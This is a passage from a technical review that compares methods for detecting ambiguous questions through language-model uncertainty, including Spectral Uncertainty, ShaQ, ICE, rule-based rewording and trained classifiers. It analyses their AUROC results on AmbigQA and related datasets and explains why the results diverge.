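The gains were larger on AmbigInst, the set of ambiguous and clear instructions, where Spectral Uncertainty scored 0.86 with both Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick and ICE scored 0.72 and 0.70. But fine degrees of similarity between answers can't have contributed much to these gains. Many AmbigInst answers contain the same words in a different order, so their embeddings lie close together. Walha and colleagues therefore made the similarity formula 100 times as sensitive for this dataset. At that setting, two answers at a distance of 0.4 have practically zero similarity, so the method treats them as completely different.

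Spectral Uncertainty was also faster than ICE, taking 32 seconds per question rather than 140, presumably because ICE needs a language model to group the answers. Semantic entropy took four seconds.

### ShaQ's span-by-span method

ShaQ, which Lee and colleagues published in May 2026, traces ambiguity to particular phrases in a question. One language model picks out the ambiguous phrases, and another writes three clarifications of each. A third answers the question five times under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning. ShaQ then works out how much each phrase contributes to the spread of answers.

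In the paper's example, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he wanted to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial bank or a riverbank. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and the model answers yes only for a customer at a financial bank.

| What the clarification settles | Entropy of the answers (nats) |
|---|---|
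| Nothing | 0.56 |
| Only the man | 0.35 |
| Only the bank | 0.35 |
| Both | 0 |

Clarifying the man removes 0.22 nats if it is done first and 0.35 if it is done second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, is the average over the possible orders, or 0.28. The bank also gets 0.28, and the two add up to the full 0.56. The leave-one-out baseline always clarifies the span in question last, so it would credit each with 0.35. Those credits add up to 0.69, which is more than the full 0.56.

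To rank questions, Lee and colleagues add up the Shapley values of all the spans in each question. By construction, the sum equals the mutual information between clarifications and answers, which is what ICE estimates. A user can consult the individual values to see which phrase to clarify, but they don't affect the ranking. If ShaQ ranks better than ICE, it must be because of its clarifications or the larger number of answers it draws. For a question with two spans, ShaQ would use 45 answers, while ICE used 15 per question in the same test.

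ShaQ also gives every combination of clarifications equal weight. In the example, a robber at a riverbank counts as much as a customer at a financial bank, even though Lee and colleagues point out that reading the man as a bank robber nearly rules out the riverbank.

With GPT-4, ShaQ's AUROC on AmbigQA was 0.658 and ICE's was 0.607. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote and grouped the answers, ICE scored higher, at 0.646 to ShaQ's 0.636. ShaQ was ahead by 0.01 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 0.03 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 200 questions, even the largest of these differences is less than one unpaired standard error, so ShaQ may be no better than ICE on AmbigQA.

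ShaQ scored 0.78 on AmbiEnt's sentence pairs and ICE scored 0.55, a difference too large to be luck. AmbiEnt's ambiguities usually lie in the wording, so a model that searches the text phrase by phrase has a good chance of finding them. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA depend on facts about the world, such as a film having had both a premiere and a general release.

The first step of both ShaQ and Spectral Uncertainty can determine a question's score before the model under test answers anything. For Spectral Uncertainty, Walha and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to judge whether the question is ambiguous and, if it isn't, to reply that no clarification is needed. That leaves only one version of the question, so the score is zero whatever the answers are. ShaQ's score should also be zero if the first model finds no ambiguous spans. A useful baseline would rank the questions by this first step alone,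 for example by the number of clarifications or spans. If it did as well as the full method, the sampled answers would not be improving the ranking.

### Why ICE scored 0.72 in one paper and 0.61 in another

Hou and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.717 for ICE on AmbigQA, and Lee and colleagues reported 0.607 with the same kind of sample. Eight more ICE results, from other models in the two later papers, range from 0.56 to 0.65. The average of all nine is 0.62.

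If the first two tests used separate random samples of about 100 ambiguous and 100 clear questions, the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.054, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Chance in sampling is an even weaker explanation if the samples overlapped, which is possible because Lee and colleagues followed the earlier paper's sampling protocol. It would also have to explain why all nine later results are lower. Those nine results aren't independent, since each paper seems to have reused one set of questions, but they come from two separate teams.

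The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Hou and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, main test | Walha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Phi-4, Llama 4 Maverick, three Qwen3 models |
| Model writing clarifications | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Examples in its prompt | The 16 most similar questions | The same 3 every time | None |
| Clarifications per question | Not given | 3 | Up to 10 |
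| Answers per clarification | 10, temperature 0.5 | 5, temperature 0.7 | 10, temperature 0.5 |
| ICE's AUROC | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56–0.65 |

The answering model is unlikely to explain the lower AUROC. GPT-4 has broader knowledge than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its answers to clarified questions should be more reliable, which should raise the AUROC. The smaller samples of answers could have slightly worsened ICE's results. With three clarifications and five answers to each, a model choosing at random between two equally likely answers to a clear question would get an average score of about 0.08 nats by chance, compared with 0.05 nats with ten clarifications and ten answers to each.

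I think the examples are the most likely explanation. For a question about when a television season came out, a search for the 16 most similar questions would probably find others about release dates, along with the annotators' readings of them. GPT-4 could then copy how the annotators interpreted such questions. Lee and colleagues' test used three fixed examples, which couldn't be matched to each question in this way. The same three were used for ShaQ's clarification step, so they may have suited ICE less well.

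A second result from Hou and colleagues also suggests that familiarity with AmbigQA mattered more than general ability. ICE scored 0.671 when the small Llama model fine-tuned on AmbigQA wrote the clarifications. That is higher than any of the nine later results, most or all of which used much more capable models for this step. A tester could check this explanation by rerunning ICE with 16 random questions in place of the 16 similar ones and everything else unchanged.

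A designer can expect a result closer to the lower figure unless they have many labelled questions similar to the ones users ask.

### Does rewriting a question remove its ambiguity?

Chen and colleagues argued in October 2026 that methods in which a language model rewrites the question have a basic flaw. The model has to understand a question to rewrite it, and understanding an ambiguous question means choosing a reading. The rewritten question may then have only that reading, so the ambiguity is lost before it can be measured.

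Their alternative uses fixed rules, rather than a language model, to make small changes to the question. Each of the eleven rules swaps a word for a dictionary synonym, expands or contracts a phrase such as "who's", adds an opening such as "Hey so", or replaces the question word. The model answers the original question and the altered ones, and the score is roughly the number of distinct meanings among all the answers. A second version of the method uses the model's internals to find the words that most affect its output, and changes only those.

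On Abg-CoQA's questions about conversations, the rule-based version had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.65, while no score based on repeated answers exceeded 0.57. The rule-based version had its highest AUROCs, 0.75 to 0.79, on AQuA, a set of questions about images. On AmbigQA, it had an AUROC of 0.63 with Qwen3-4B but 0.50 and 0.52 with the other two models, where semantic entropy did better.

The rules sometimes narrow a question to one of its possible meanings. One of them changes "Who won?" to "Which person won?", which excludes a team, and "When" to "At what time", which no longer suggests a year as the answer. Hou and colleagues list both ambiguities, person or team and year or date, among those their clarification model should look for.

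There is little direct evidence for the argument. On AQuA, free paraphrasing by a language model gave an AUROC of 0.64, about the same as no rewording, while the version that changes only important words gave 0.71. Chen and colleagues also had a language model carry out their rules, and AUROC fell on all four datasets, but the drop on AmbigQA, from 0.630 to 0.617, was far smaller than the margin of error for 500 questions. They didn't test ICE.

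Hou and colleagues' result with human-written clarifications better tests whether the argument applies to ICE. When they replaced the model's clarifications with AmbigQA's rewrites, each of which has a single reading, ICE's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.90. On AmbigInst it rose from 0.81 to 0.97. If resolving the ambiguity destroyed the signal, these questions should have given the worst results.

Rewrites reveal ambiguity only if they resolve the question in different ways. If five paraphrases all specify the country of Georgia, the model will answer "Tbilisi" every time, and the answers will not reveal the ambiguity. If one clarification specifies the country and another the state, the model will give two different answers, and ICE measures the difference between them. Chen and colleagues are therefore right about paraphrasing, and about ICE when the clarification model identifies only one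 reading, but they are wrong if they mean that any method that resolves the question must lose the ambiguity.

The 0.90 overstates how well ICE could detect ambiguity in practice. AmbigQA's annotators wrote one rewrite for each answer they found to an ambiguous question, so supplying the rewrites comes close to supplying the label. The rewrites don't fully reveal the label, though. A question with only one version would score zero, and the clear questions averaged 0.53 nats, so at least some of them had more than one version. The result is best read as a rough upper limit for ICE with perfect clarifications.

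Rewording by rule, like repeated sampling, can miss an ambiguous question when the model keeps giving the same answer. With Gemma-3-27B on AQuA, the rule-based detector missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions at its best cut-off. In 154 of these, it was unclear which object the question meant, and for 69 of those 154 the model gave at most two distinct answers across all versions of the question. It often answered about the most obvious object, even when the rewording swapped in a synonym or added "Hey so".

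### Classifiers trained on the labels

Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained classifiers on about 10,000 AmbigQA questions and got AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 with five models. A plain logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations did equally well, scoring 0.71 on the last layer and 0.73 on a middle one. Since the uncertainty scores alone got about 0.54, most of the useful information was probably in the activations.

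These AUROCs are far below the 0.99 that AU-Probe reached on medical questions rewritten by GPT-4o. AmbigQA's questions all come from real searches, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising one model's rewriting style. It can still learn which topics and phrasings the annotators tended to call ambiguous. Min and colleagues' BERT classifier, which used only the wording, did somewhat better than guessing. Comparing these results with a words-only classifier on the same 2,002 questions would show how much the activations add.

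The same classifiers did worse on other data, with AUROCs of about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.65 on NCQA. The labels may partly explain this. A small language model made the TriviaQA labels, and NCQA has only 234 training questions and mostly records conflicting evidence.

No method in these tests reached 0.70 on AmbigQA without using AmbigQA's own annotations. The closest was Spectral Uncertainty with Phi-4, at 0.69. The trained classifiers learned from AmbigQA's labels, and ICE's best results relied on similar annotated questions or on the human-written rewrites.

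Labelling errors lower all of these figures. If 15% of the labels in each group were wrong and the errors were unrelated to the scores, an observed AUROC of 0.62 would correspond to a true AUROC of 0.67, and 0.72 to 0.81. Semantic entropy's 0.54 would rise only to 0.56. This correction is less reliable for the trained classifiers, because they may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

### Do stronger models do better?

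These tests show no clear trend with model size. Semantic entropy got 0.53 with Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and 0.46 with the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. For ICE, Walha and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.61, 0.56 and 0.65 with Qwen3 models of 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, each with a margin of error of about ±0.08.

There is little reason to expect semantic entropy to get better at ranking ambiguous questions above clear ones as models improve. Better models guess less, which removes some of the noise from the scores of clear questions, but they may also settle on one reading of an ambiguous question more consistently, which would lower its score.

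ICE could improve a good deal, mainly through better clarifications. Human-written clarifications brought it to 0.90 even though GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was answering the questions. That model could give different answers once the readings were spelled out, but ICE lacked a model that could find the readings. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote the clarifications in the main tests. Both are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, which have more factual knowledge and can search the web for the second film or the earlier premiere. Repeating Hou and colleagues' test with one of these newer models writing the clarifications, and without retrieved examples, would show how much of the gap between 0.62 and 0.90 better clarifications can close.
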